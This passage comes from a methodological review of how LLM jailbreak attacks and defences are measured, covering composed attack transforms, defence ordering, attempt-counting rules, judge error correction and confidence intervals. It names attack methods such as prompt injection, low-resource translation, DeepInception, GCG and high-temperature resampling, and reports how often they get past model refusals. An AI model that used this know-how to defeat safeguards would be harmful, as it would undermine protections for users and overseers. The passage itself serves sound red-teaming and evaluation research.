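Many chains failed to produce complete prompts. When symbol noise came first, most chains produced none, because the next transform removed the noise or couldn't work with the text. Misleading claims about ethics survived much better, averaging about 420 complete prompts out of 520. Bugnot and colleagues then dropped every pair with fewer complete prompts than the median for that model, which was 134 for DeepSeek.

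Between 5% and 14% of the 132 ordered pairs (roughly 7 to 18) passed both tests, depending on the model. These percentages include the dropped pairs in the denominator, so the share among the remaining pairs is about twice as high.

Little of this carried over between models. According to the text, no pair improved on both of its components for all three. Some chains ending in a series of example answers passed on DeepSeek and GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4. One table is inconsistent with the text. It marks misleading claims followed by fictional framing as a gain on all three models, but the text explains that chains ending in fictional framing did worse than fictional framing alone. Comparing such chains with both components matters because adding the fictional frame greatly improves a weak transform, even though the attacker would do better to use the frame by itself.

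Part of the disagreement between models may come from the prompts. Completeness depends only on the prompt, so all three models should have the same counts if they received the same texts. Bugnot and colleagues report separate counts and thresholds for each model, which suggests that they generated the prompts again for each model.

### What "beats each alone" required

The validity test requires neither a minimum margin nor statistical significance, so any difference in the observed rates is enough. On DeepSeek, symbol noise and prompt injection (an instruction to ignore earlier instructions) each succeeded on 0.4% of requests. A chain of the two with 140 complete prompts would need only one success (0.7%) to beat both. Some of the 132 pairs would probably pass by chance.

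The two sides of the comparison also cover different prompts. The rate for a pair counts only the prompts where both transforms persisted, while the rates for single transforms use all 520. In the invented grid, character noise alone succeeds on 40 of 200 items, or 20%. Suppose a second, weaker transform persists together with the noise on only 100 items, and those include 30 of the 40 successes, so noise alone succeeds on 30% of them. If the pair succeeds on 25 of the 100, its 25% is higher than the 20% for noise, even though adding the second transform lowered the success rate on the same items from 30% to 25%.

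A fair test of a pair's combined effect compares it with the single-transform results on the same subset of items. Estimating what an attacker gains from sending the chain requires all the items, including the prompts where a transform was lost. Both results are worth reporting, because a chain that rarely comes out intact can still look strong on the few prompts where it does.

The persistence classifiers also add some error. In a test on 266 combined prompts, they agreed with human labels 91.67% of the time on average. A complete prompt needs two correct verdicts, which happens about 84% of the time if the errors are independent.

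Bugnot and colleagues conclude that the models are broadly resilient to simple two-step attacks. They didn't test comprehension on benign questions, so this conclusion is hard to assess for transforms that damage the text. Chains that combined prompt injection with symbol noise, translation, encoding or paraphrase averaged 338 complete prompts and a success rate of 0.76%. The models may have recognised and refused these requests or failed to understand some of them. The finding that most chains fail to beat their components holds either way, since an attacker gains nothing from a request that the model can't understand.

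### Two defences in two orders

Defences have order effects too. Luo and Han combined a self-reminder, which adds a safety reminder to the request, with an in-context defence, which adds ten examples of refusals to the input. They measured the average percentage reduction in attack success over five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

| Defence | Average reduction in attack success | Average change in usefulness |
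|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder alone | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Refusal examples alone | 12.1% | −1.5% |
| Self-reminder, then refusal examples | 21.9% | −9.7% |
| Refusal examples, then self-reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% |

Putting the refusal examples first gives more protection but also lowers usefulness more. Usefulness here is a model judge's rating of answers to ordinary requests, measured on three other models.

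The averages overstate how general the difference in protection is, because about two thirds of it comes from one of the ten combinations of attack and model. In that combination, the attack targets GPT-3.5 using a fixed template with an optimised ending. With up to 15 attempts per request, it broke 78 of 100 requests when the self-reminder came first and 22 when the refusal examples did. On a single attempt the rates were 37.9% and 2.9%, so this gap is too large to be due to chance. Without that combination, the average reduction is 21.9% with the self-reminder first and 25.2% with the refusal examples first. Putting the self-reminder first protects slightly better in four of the ten combinations, and the two orders tie in one.

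The result is good evidence that order can matter a great deal for a particular attack and model, but only weak evidence that refusal examples should generally come first. A sweep that includes both modifications therefore needs a separate column for each order. A component that modifies the input also needs to be tested together with any output guard, because Luo and Han caution that it may change how the guard behaves.

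## Scoring responses and defining the success rate

To compute a success rate from a model's answers, the experimenter chooses a judge to label each answer and a rule for combining the labels when an item has more than one. These choices differ between papers that all report an "attack success rate", so two published rates may measure different things.

### What a success rate estimates

In the invented grid, 40 of 200 misspelt requests succeed against the undefended model. These requests mainly represent others that people might send, so the observed 20% is an estimate of the success rate in that wider population. That rate, the *estimand*, depends on four choices: which requests the items represent, what counts as a success, what the attacker can do, and how repeated attempts count.

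Chouldechova and colleagues took this way of thinking from measurement theory in the social sciences. In the notation of the first section, the estimand for one attempt per item is

$$\alpha = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\, s\big(M(D(T(x))),\; x\big) = 1 \,\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the population of requests, and *s* is the correct label under the chosen success criterion. A sweep has access to neither, so it uses 200 items in place of the population and a judge's labels in place of *s*. Both substitutions can introduce error. The attacker's conditions include the model's settings and whether the attacker tuned the transform on the test requests.

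Researchers often compare success rates across types of harm without considering what population of requests each set represents. If a model answers 30% of the adult-content requests in a benchmark and 10% of the hate-speech requests, it may be weaker on adult content, or the benchmark's adult-content requests may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that benchmarks rarely try to match difficulty across categories. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of the requests users actually send.

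### Rules for counting attempts

Suppose an experimenter sends four items through two transforms, character noise and translation, with two attempts each. These labels are invented, and 1 means the attack succeeded.

| Item | Noise, attempt 1 | Noise, attempt 2 | Translation, attempt 1 | Translation, attempt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
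| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write $Y_{ikv}$ for the label of item *i* on attempt *k* with variant *v*, dropping any subscript that doesn't vary. There are *n* items, *K* attempts and *V* variants. Luo and Han list the rules in common use, and the same 16 labels give rates from 25% to 75%:

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate (noise) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i Y_{i1}$ | 25% |
| Average over attempts (noise) | $\frac{1}{nK}\sum_i\sum_k Y_{ik}$ | 25% |
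| Success in any of *K* attempts (noise) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_k Y_{ik}$ | 50% |
| Success of any variant (first attempts) | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_v Y_{iv}$ | 50% |
| Success within a fixed budget | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_{k,v} Y_{ikv}$ | 75% |

The one-shot rate and the average estimate the same quantity, but the average is more stable. The other three rules take a maximum, so an extra attempt can raise the rate but never lower it.

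Luo and Han use the fixed-budget rule in CASCADE. They sort attacks into groups, give every attack in a group the same number of queries per request, and divide those queries among the attack's variants. With a budget of 36, an attack that translates requests into nine languages gets four attempts per language, while one with three templates gets 12 attempts per template. This stops an attack from scoring higher just because it has more variants. The total number of model calls can still differ, because some attacks also call other models to write their prompts.

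The rate at which at least one variant succeeds is easy to confuse with the rate for the best single variant, partly because papers use the label "Top-1" for both. In the example, noise and translation each succeed on 25% of first attempts, so the best single transform scores 25%, while an attacker who can try both on every item scores 50%.

### How attempts add up

If one attempt on a request succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. When the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the chance of at least one success is

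$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.01, the probability of at least one success rises from 1% for a single attempt to about 60% for 90 attempts, even though the individual attempts are no more effective.

The formula can fail for the average success rate of a test set because some requests succeed far more often than others, as the earlier example with 12 attempts showed. The table below shows how large the error can be, using data from Luo and Han, who sent 100 harmful requests, unchanged, to several models up to 80 times each. The last column applies the formula to the average in the second column.

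| Model | Average success per attempt | At least one success in 5 | At least one success in 80 | Formula's prediction for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 32.9% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 46% | 67% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 16% | 27% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.6% | 7% | 11% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5% | 5% | 9% | 94% |

On GPT-4o, a few requests succeed often and most never do, so repeating them achieves little. Luo and Han suggest that some of the successful requests may no longer violate safety policies. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 look equally safe on a single attempt, but after 80 attempts they are 31 points apart. A comparison of models or defences can therefore depend on the query budget, and a single-attempt rate isn't enough to predict the rate at a larger budget.

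### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attacks mixed two counting rules. In 2023, Huang and colleagues introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the model's sampling settings and leaves the request unchanged. They reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request.

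Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers per request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted it. GCG ran 500 search steps and then collected one answer. Generation Exploitation's 89% is therefore in effect a success rate for the best of 392 attempts, while GCG's 31% is for a single attempt. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. For a closer comparison, they suggest letting GCG try 392 of the strings from its search.

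They then tested whether the sampling settings had much effect. With the same model and 100 harmful requests, they collected 49 answers to each request under every setting. The one-shot success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the model's choice of words is most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely for many requests but gave others a small chance where they had almost none, and many of those succeeded within 49 attempts.

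From cases like this, Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. If either condition fails, a larger sample does not fix the problem. *Conceptual coherence* requires the two estimands to be worth comparing, which rules out comparing one attempt with 392. *Measurement validity* requires each observed rate to measure its estimand accurately, which depends on the items and the judge.

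### Resampling the unchanged request

The resampling baseline described above can have a very high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks and sent each one unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one of the 50 answers succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the earlier study, the best attack scored 88% on this model, and most of the others scored below 60%.

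The 83% figure is less alarming than it looks because many of these 160 requests were harmless, the sampling temperature was far above normal, the judge differed from the one in the earlier study, and Llama 2 is an old model. The result does show that when an attack gets 50 attempts, beating a baseline that gets only one is poor evidence that the attack is effective.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. None of their 50 harmful requests succeeded on Llama 2 in a single attempt, according to a judge that follows a written rubric. When they tried each request 100 times, half of the requests succeeded at least once. An informal check by hand gave about 42%.

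Giving the baseline as many queries as the attack can change the conclusion about whether the attack helps. In Luo and Han's tests on Vicuna, four attacks that use a language model to write the prompt succeeded on 70% to 91% of requests with a budget of 80 queries. Repeating the plain request 80 times succeeded on 98%, so all four attacks did worse than repetition, although they beat the 33% success rate of a single plain attempt. On GPT-4o, five plain attempts succeeded on 7 of 100 requests, while three well-known role-play templates succeeded on none, probably because newer models have learned to refuse them.

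How the attempts are arranged matters as well as how many there are. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna: DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, and a rewriting attack, which rephrases it round by round. DeepInception got one answer per request and scored 32%, while rewriting ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each and scored 64%. When DeepInception was allowed five answers per request and rewriting only one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%.

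The change left rewriting with both fewer starting points and fewer answers, so the experiment can't separate the two causes, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. For a sweep, the lesson is to fix the budget in advance and, if possible, report the rate at several budgets.

### Translation under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the clearest test of how much the choice of judge can affect a ranking. They used 50 harmful requests to try eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), and three judges scored the results.

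The keyword judge counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second judge is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is Qwen3-30B with the rubric from StrongREJECT, a benchmark for judging jailbreaks. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (*r* = 1 or 0) and rates how specific (*u*) and how convincing (*c*) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

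$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{u + c - 2}{8}$$

and a score above 0.5 counts as a success. An answer rated 4 and 3 passes with 0.625, while two ratings of 3 give exactly 0.5 and fail.

The table shows three of the eight attacks and the unchanged requests, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
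| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unchanged requests | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the rubric, where it did worse than sending the request unchanged. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna answers that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such answers as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they give no help. The classifier gave DeepInception no successes, while the rubric gave it 37.3%, so the classifier's strictness doesn't simply fall between that of the other two methods.

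Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the full experiment, so they make no claims of statistical significance. They tested only small models and 50 requests. Nobody has checked their rubric judge against independent human labels in this setting, and the same Qwen model also helped write or select prompts for two of the attacks, including persuasion. Chance can hardly explain a 93-point gap between two judges, but it could explain some of the smaller differences between attacks.

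### Correcting for judge error

Two error rates describe a judge that gives yes-or-no labels. The true positive rate *t* is the share of real successes that it labels as successes, and the false positive rate *f* is the share of real failures that it labels as successes. If the real success rate is α, the expected observed rate is

$$p = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

The first term counts the successes that the judge catches, and the second counts the failures that it mistakes for successes. Solving for α gives

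$$\alpha = \frac{p - f}{t - f}$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

Both defended translation cells in the invented grid have 28 successes out of 200, or 14%. Suppose the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% on translated text. The corrected rate is

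$$\frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

or 5%. In counts, 10 of the 200 answers are real successes, and the judge catches nine of them. It also mislabels 19 of the 190 failures, which brings the total to 28. Two thirds of the recorded successes are errors, even though the judge is right 90% of the time.

Correcting for the same error rates lowers the success rate in the undefended translation cell from 15% to 6.25%. Unchanged requests succeed 5% of the time without a defence, so if the judge is accurate on plain English, translation barely helps the attacker. Under these assumptions, there were few successful attacks for the defences to block, so the results are weak evidence for the first section's possible conclusion that translation defeats both defences.

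This judge overstates real success rates below 50% and understates those above it. Defended cells usually have low rates, so false positives cause most of the error there and can make a good defence look mediocre.

### Error rates for each transform and defence

If every cell had the same error rates, the correction would change the success rates but not their order. The order can change when the error rates differ between cells. This is likely because translation produces answers that only translate the request, and a defence can change the style or length of the answers.

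Suppose the paraphraser leads to plainer refusals, so the judge's false positive rate in the translation cells is 5% with the paraphraser and 10% with the normaliser. The judge still marks 14% of responses as successes in both cells, but the corrected rate is 10.6% with the paraphraser, about twice as high as the 5% with the normaliser.

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a real success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The observed rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's errors are mostly false positives on the first model and false negatives on the second. They also cite an attack paper in which the choice of judge reversed the order of two older Claude models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude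 3.5 Sonnet, while a model judge gave 64% and 36%.

Luo and Han's judge agreed with human labels on 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% of answers from defended ones. This difference may come from how the experiments were selected rather than from the defences. Four of the ten experiments in the check were chosen because their automatic labels looked questionable, and the reported percentages are consistent with all four being in the undefended group.

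The way they drew the sample also limits its use. From each experiment, they took 25 answers that automated judges had labelled as successes and 25 labelled as failures. This kind of sample measures how often each label is right, not the true and false positive rates. In the invented cell, nine of the 28 success labels are right (32%), but the true positive rate is 90%. A designer who samples this way has to weight the results by how common each label is before using them in the correction.

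### The uncertainty of the correction

The error rates are themselves estimates, usually from a set of answers that people have labelled. If this set contains $m_1$ real successes and $m_0$ real failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \alpha^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1}\right]$$

according to Lee and colleagues. The first term in the brackets is the ordinary sampling error of the cell, which the next section covers. The second comes from estimating the false positive rate, and the third from estimating the true positive rate.

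Suppose people labelled 100 real failures and 100 real successes on translated text and found the error rates used above. For the cell with 28 successes, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from 0% to about 14%. The corrected estimate of 5% is more accurate on average than the raw 14%, but it is very uncertain. Uncertainty in the false positive rate accounts for 57% of its variance, and uncertainty in the true positive rate for less than 1%. A small change in the false positive rate has a large effect, as the corrected success rate would be 7.3% if the false positive rate were 8% and 2.6% if it were 12%.

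When few attacks succeed, human labels are therefore most useful on failures. Failures are also easier to collect, because a cell with a real success rate of 5% has only about 10 successes to label. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between successes and failures.

The factor in front of the brackets makes the correction unreliable for a poor judge. If *t* − *f* falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the values in the brackets stay the same, the factor becomes 16 times as large and the interval about four times as wide. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning and notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them.

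Simulation can account for uncertainty in both the sample and the judge's error rates without a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used a model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, and estimated the judge's error rates from 164 human-labelled pairs. It then repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a new sample of papers and new error rates consistent with those labels, and took the middle 95% of the corrected results. A sweep could do the same by resampling items. The method still assumes that the judge's error rates are constant within the group of responses it corrects.

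*Prediction-powered inference* doesn't require estimates of the two error rates. People label a random sample of the answers in a cell, and the method adjusts the judge's success rate for the whole cell by the average gap between their labels and the judge's. Suppose the judge counts 14% of all the translated answers as successes. In a random sample of 50, it finds seven successes and people find three. The gap is 8 percentage points, so the corrected rate for the cell is 6%. The sample has to come from the same cell, because Lee and colleagues show that the result can be biased if the labelled answers differ from the rest.

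*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends this approach and provides software for it, which does not report results with fewer than 15 human labels. Researchers often report that their judge agrees well with people and then run statistical tests on its raw scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this practice produced too many false findings. For numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect" by the usual standards, and some risk remained for yes-or-no labels.

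Collecting human labels for every cell takes a lot of work. In the invented 12-cell grid, 200 labels per cell would total 2,400, which is every answer in the grid, so in a sweep this small people might as well label everything. The correction saves work when cells contain thousands of answers, or when several cells can share error rates because a check on each shows similar mistakes.

### Judge errors over repeated attempts

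The correction above applies to single answers. Under a rule that counts any success in *K* attempts, the judge gets *K* chances to make a false positive. If it mislabels 1% of failures and the errors are independent, 50 attempts produce at least one false success for

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

of the items, even if no attack ever works. A judge that looks excellent on single answers can therefore be useless for a best-of-50 rate. When Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged requests to Llama 2 100 times each, keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%. Some of the "successful" answers were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

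Judge errors may not be independent, since a judge could make the same mistake on every answer to a request. The calculation therefore shows a possible problem but does not predict its size. To measure the real effect, people need to check the final result for each item, including the answer that made it count as a success. For items recorded as failures, they need to check every attempt, because the judge may have missed a real success.

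## Uncertainty in one cell and in the difference between two

In the invented grid, the composed transform succeeds on 52 of 200 requests against the spelling normaliser and on 30 against the paraphraser. Another sample of 200 requests would give somewhat different counts, even with the same system and a perfect judge. Each success rate therefore needs an interval, and the difference between the two needs a test.

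### Intervals for a single rate

The *standard error* is the typical distance between the rate in a sample and the true rate. For an observed rate $\hat p$ from *n* independent items, the usual estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The simple 95% interval, called the *normal interval*, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of $\hat p$. For 52 successes out of 200, it is 26% plus or minus 6.1 percentage points. Over many repetitions of the experiment, about 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain the true rate.

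The normal interval fails when the success rate is near zero, which is where a good defence should keep it. With no successes in 200 requests, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that no request could ever succeed. With one success, the interval extends below zero.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. It contains every rate α that satisfies

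$$|\hat p-\alpha| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the success rate that gives a 2.5% chance of a count at or below the observed one, and its lower limit is the rate that gives a 2.5% chance of a count at or above it. For no successes in 200 trials, the upper limit solves $(1-\alpha)^{200}=0.025$, which gives 1.8%.

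| Successes out of 200 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 19.9% to 32.1% | 20.4% to 32.5% | 20.1% to 32.7% |
| 1 | −0.5% to 1.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% | 0.01% to 2.8% |
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.9% | 0% to 1.8% |

A defence that stopped all 200 requests in a test could therefore still let through 18 in every 1,000. The upper limit on the share let through is higher for smaller tests. In the grid of Zhang and colleagues, where Prompt Guard stopped all 50 translated requests, it is 7.1%.

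*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) measured how often each kind of interval contains the true rate, using simulated test results with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 items, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The shortfall can be larger at low rates. If the true rate is 2%, a 95% normal interval from 200 items contains it about 91% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are usually wider than necessary.

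*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends normal intervals for tests with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that these intervals work when there are thousands. Most sweeps have hundreds of items or fewer per cell, so the Wilson interval is the safer default.

### The same items under two defences

The Wilson interval for the paraphraser's 30 successes runs from 10.7% to 20.6%, so it slightly overlaps the normaliser's. The true rates can differ even when the intervals overlap. A standard test for two separate samples gives a *p-value* of about 0.006, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal.

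But the samples aren't separate, because both defences received the same 200 items. The right test depends on how many items succeeded under both, which the grid doesn't show. Here are two possibilities with the same totals:

| Items that succeed (invented) | Large overlap | Small overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Under both defences | 22 | 5 |
| Only with the normaliser | 30 | 47 |
| Only with the paraphraser | 8 | 25 |
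| Under neither | 140 | 123 |
| Paired p-value | 0.0004 | 0.01 |
| 95% interval for the 11-point difference | 5.2 to 16.8 points | 2.8 to 19.2 points |

The p-values come from *McNemar's test*, which uses only the *discordant* items, the ones with different outcomes under the two defences. If the defences were equally good, a discordant item would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* items in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

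$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

This is 12.7 for a split of 30 to 8 and 6.7 for a split of 47 to 25. The surplus is 22 items in both cases, but a surplus that large is less likely in 38 coin tosses than in 72. Some software applies a continuity correction, which gives slightly larger p-values. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that uses exact binomial probabilities for fewer than 25 discordant items and the continuity correction otherwise. The correction would give p-values of about 0.0007 and 0.013 here.

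The unpaired p-value lies between the two paired ones because the unpaired test in effect assumes the overlap expected by chance, about eight items. The totals alone allow any overlap from 0 to 30, so the paired p-value could be anywhere from 0.015 to less than 0.00001.

Miller expects pairing to help in most comparisons of models, since different models tend to find the same questions hard. But two defences may have opposite weaknesses. If the normaliser fails mainly on foreign misspellings and the paraphraser on something else, they could share fewer failures than expected by chance, and the paired interval would be wider than the unpaired one. The paired test is still right, because the unpaired interval would be too narrow.

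### Test sets of 100 to 500 requests

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and that some papers use as few as 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. Beyer and colleagues consider an interval this wide too imprecise for reliable comparisons between systems.

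They illustrate the problem with an OpenAI paper that claimed its o1 model, from 2024, refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than other leading models. They compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using counts estimated from a chart and unpaired tests:

| Test set | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 harmless prompts (XSTest) | 232 | 222 | 0.12 |
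| 313 harmful prompts (StrongREJECT), automated judge | 274 | 247 | 0.004 |
| The same 313 prompts, human labels | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

So the public data don't establish an improvement on both counts, and the apparent gain on harmful requests mostly disappears with human labels. Beyer and colleagues still consider the paper's overall findings sound, because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal sets.

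Their tests ignore the pairing, however. On XSTest, o1 got 18 prompts wrong and Claude got 28. If Claude's errors included all 18 of o1's, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.002. If the two models had no errors in common, it would give 0.14. The published totals therefore can't show whether the difference on harmless prompts is significant.

### Where the variation comes from

An interval covers only the sources of variation that the experiment repeated. In a sweep there are at least five:

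| Source | What to repeat | What the conclusion can then cover |
|---|---|---|
| Response sampling | The same text, several times | All responses to these exact texts |
| Random transform | The transform, with new seeds | All versions it could make of these items |
| Items | More requests from the same source | Requests like those in the sample |
| Judge | Some of the labelling, by people | Success by human standards, not just the judge's |
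| Model | The sweep, on more models | Models like those tested, if there are enough |

The intervals for the invented grid account for the first three sources of uncertainty, since each item is a different request with its own misspellings and its own sampled response. They are based on the assumption that the items are a random sample from a wider population. Beyer and colleagues expect the uncertainty about real-world robustness to be much larger, partly because real requests differ from those in a benchmark.

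The intervals don't account for uncertainty from choices that are the same for every item, such as the judge, the model or the wording of a framing template.

A study with many attacks may still have few templates. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, made 22,500 attacks on five open models to study how the instructions given to an attacker affect its success. They found higher success rates when the instructions included examples and lower ones when they defined the harm. But the instructions, including their examples and definitions, came from only five original templates. It's hard to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of something else in the templates that had them, however many attacks each template produced.

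Response sampling matters most when an attack searches for a prompt and stops at the first success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) cautions that some of these prompts pass a single evaluation only by chance, so the reported success rate can drop sharply when each prompt must pass repeated evaluations.

Sometimes the narrower population is the right one. A team that sends the same 200 requests after every software update may only want to know whether the system has changed on those requests. In that case, the team needs repeated responses to each request and can ignore the uncertainty from sampling items.

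### Ten responses to each of 100 items

Suppose a cell has 100 items with ten responses each, and 200 of the 1,000 responses are successes. If the responses were independent, the 95% margin of error around the 20% success rate would be 2.5 points. But if 20 of the items always succeed and the other 80 never do, the last nine responses to each item add no information, and the correct margin is 7.8 points, the same as for 100 independent responses.

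Most cells will be between these extremes. If item *i* succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each of *K* responses, the variance of the average rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i)+\frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right]$$

The first term comes from differences between items, and the second from response sampling. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them *data noise* and *prediction noise*. More responses reduce only the second term, while more items reduce both. If the average rate is 20% and the two terms are equal for a single response, the margins are:

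| Design | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 response each | ±7.8 points |
| 100 items, 10 responses each | ±5.8 points |
| 100 items, unlimited responses | ±5.5 points |
| 1,000 items, 1 response each | ±2.5 points |

The second and fourth designs use the same number of responses, but the one with more items is more than twice as precise.

A *clustered standard error* accounts for this without requiring the probabilities $p_i$. With $Y_{ik}$ for the labels as before, write $\bar Y$ for the overall rate and *N* for the total number of responses. Miller's formula is equivalent to

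$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\sum_k (Y_{ik}-\bar Y)\Big)^2}$$

up to a small-sample adjustment. The deviations are added within each item before squaring, so ten labels that all deviate in the same direction count heavily. In the extreme example, each of the 20 successful items has a sum of 8 and each of the others has a sum of −2. The standard error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{20\times 64+80\times 4}}{1000}=0.04$$

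or 4 points, which gives the margin of 7.8.

When every item has the same number of responses, averaging each item's responses and treating the averages as the data gives practically the same answer. *scBench* (2026), a benchmark of gene-data analysis for AI agents, averages three runs for each of its 394 tasks, then calculates the interval from the 394 averages.

Different transforms of one item also form a cluster. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. Clustering by problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The same applies to the averages over the four harmful rows of the invented grid, since the 800 attempts per defence come from 200 items.

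Another approach is to resample whole items. The analyst draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the labels for each drawn item together. The analyst repeats this several thousand times and calculates the difference between the defences for each sample. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval. Keeping the labels together preserves both the clustering and the pairing. Chandrahas's library includes this method for single rates.

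Clustered standard errors and item resampling both support conclusions about similar requests sent to this model with these transforms and defences. Both are less reliable with few items. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors and the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples individual observations, gave intervals that were too narrow for small samples. Resampling also can't estimate the uncertainty in a cell with no successes, because every new sample will have none either.

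### Models with item effects

A *mixed-effects logistic model* analyses all the cells together and estimates how much the items differ. For a single transform, let $p_{id}$ be the probability that item *i* succeeds under defence *d*. The model is

$$\log\frac{p_{id}}{1-p_{id}}=\mu+\beta_d+u_i+v_{id}$$

The left side is the *log-odds* of success. The *fixed effect* $\beta_d$ is specific to defence $d$. The *random effects* $u_i$ and $v_{id}$ are treated as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero. $u_i$ measures how easily item $i$ succeeds in general, and $v_{id}$ measures how much easier or harder it is under defence $d$. Estimating $v_{id}$ requires several responses per item in each cell. If the analyst has them but omits $v_{id}$, the model will treat the repeated responses as more independent than they are and can make a difference between defences look too certain.

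Items can vary a great deal. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applies a model of this type to attacks on several LLMs, including GPT-4o from 2024. The variance was 2.32 between prompts and 0.36 between human participants. The prompt variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.52 in log-odds, so if an average prompt succeeds 20% of the time, one that is a standard deviation easier succeeds 53% of the time and one that is a standard deviation harder 5%. A similar analysis in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) gave a larger prompt variance of 3.67.

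With this much variation, the rate for an average item (20% in the example) differs from the average rate over items (about 26%). A report that gives success rates from a mixed model should therefore average the predictions over items.

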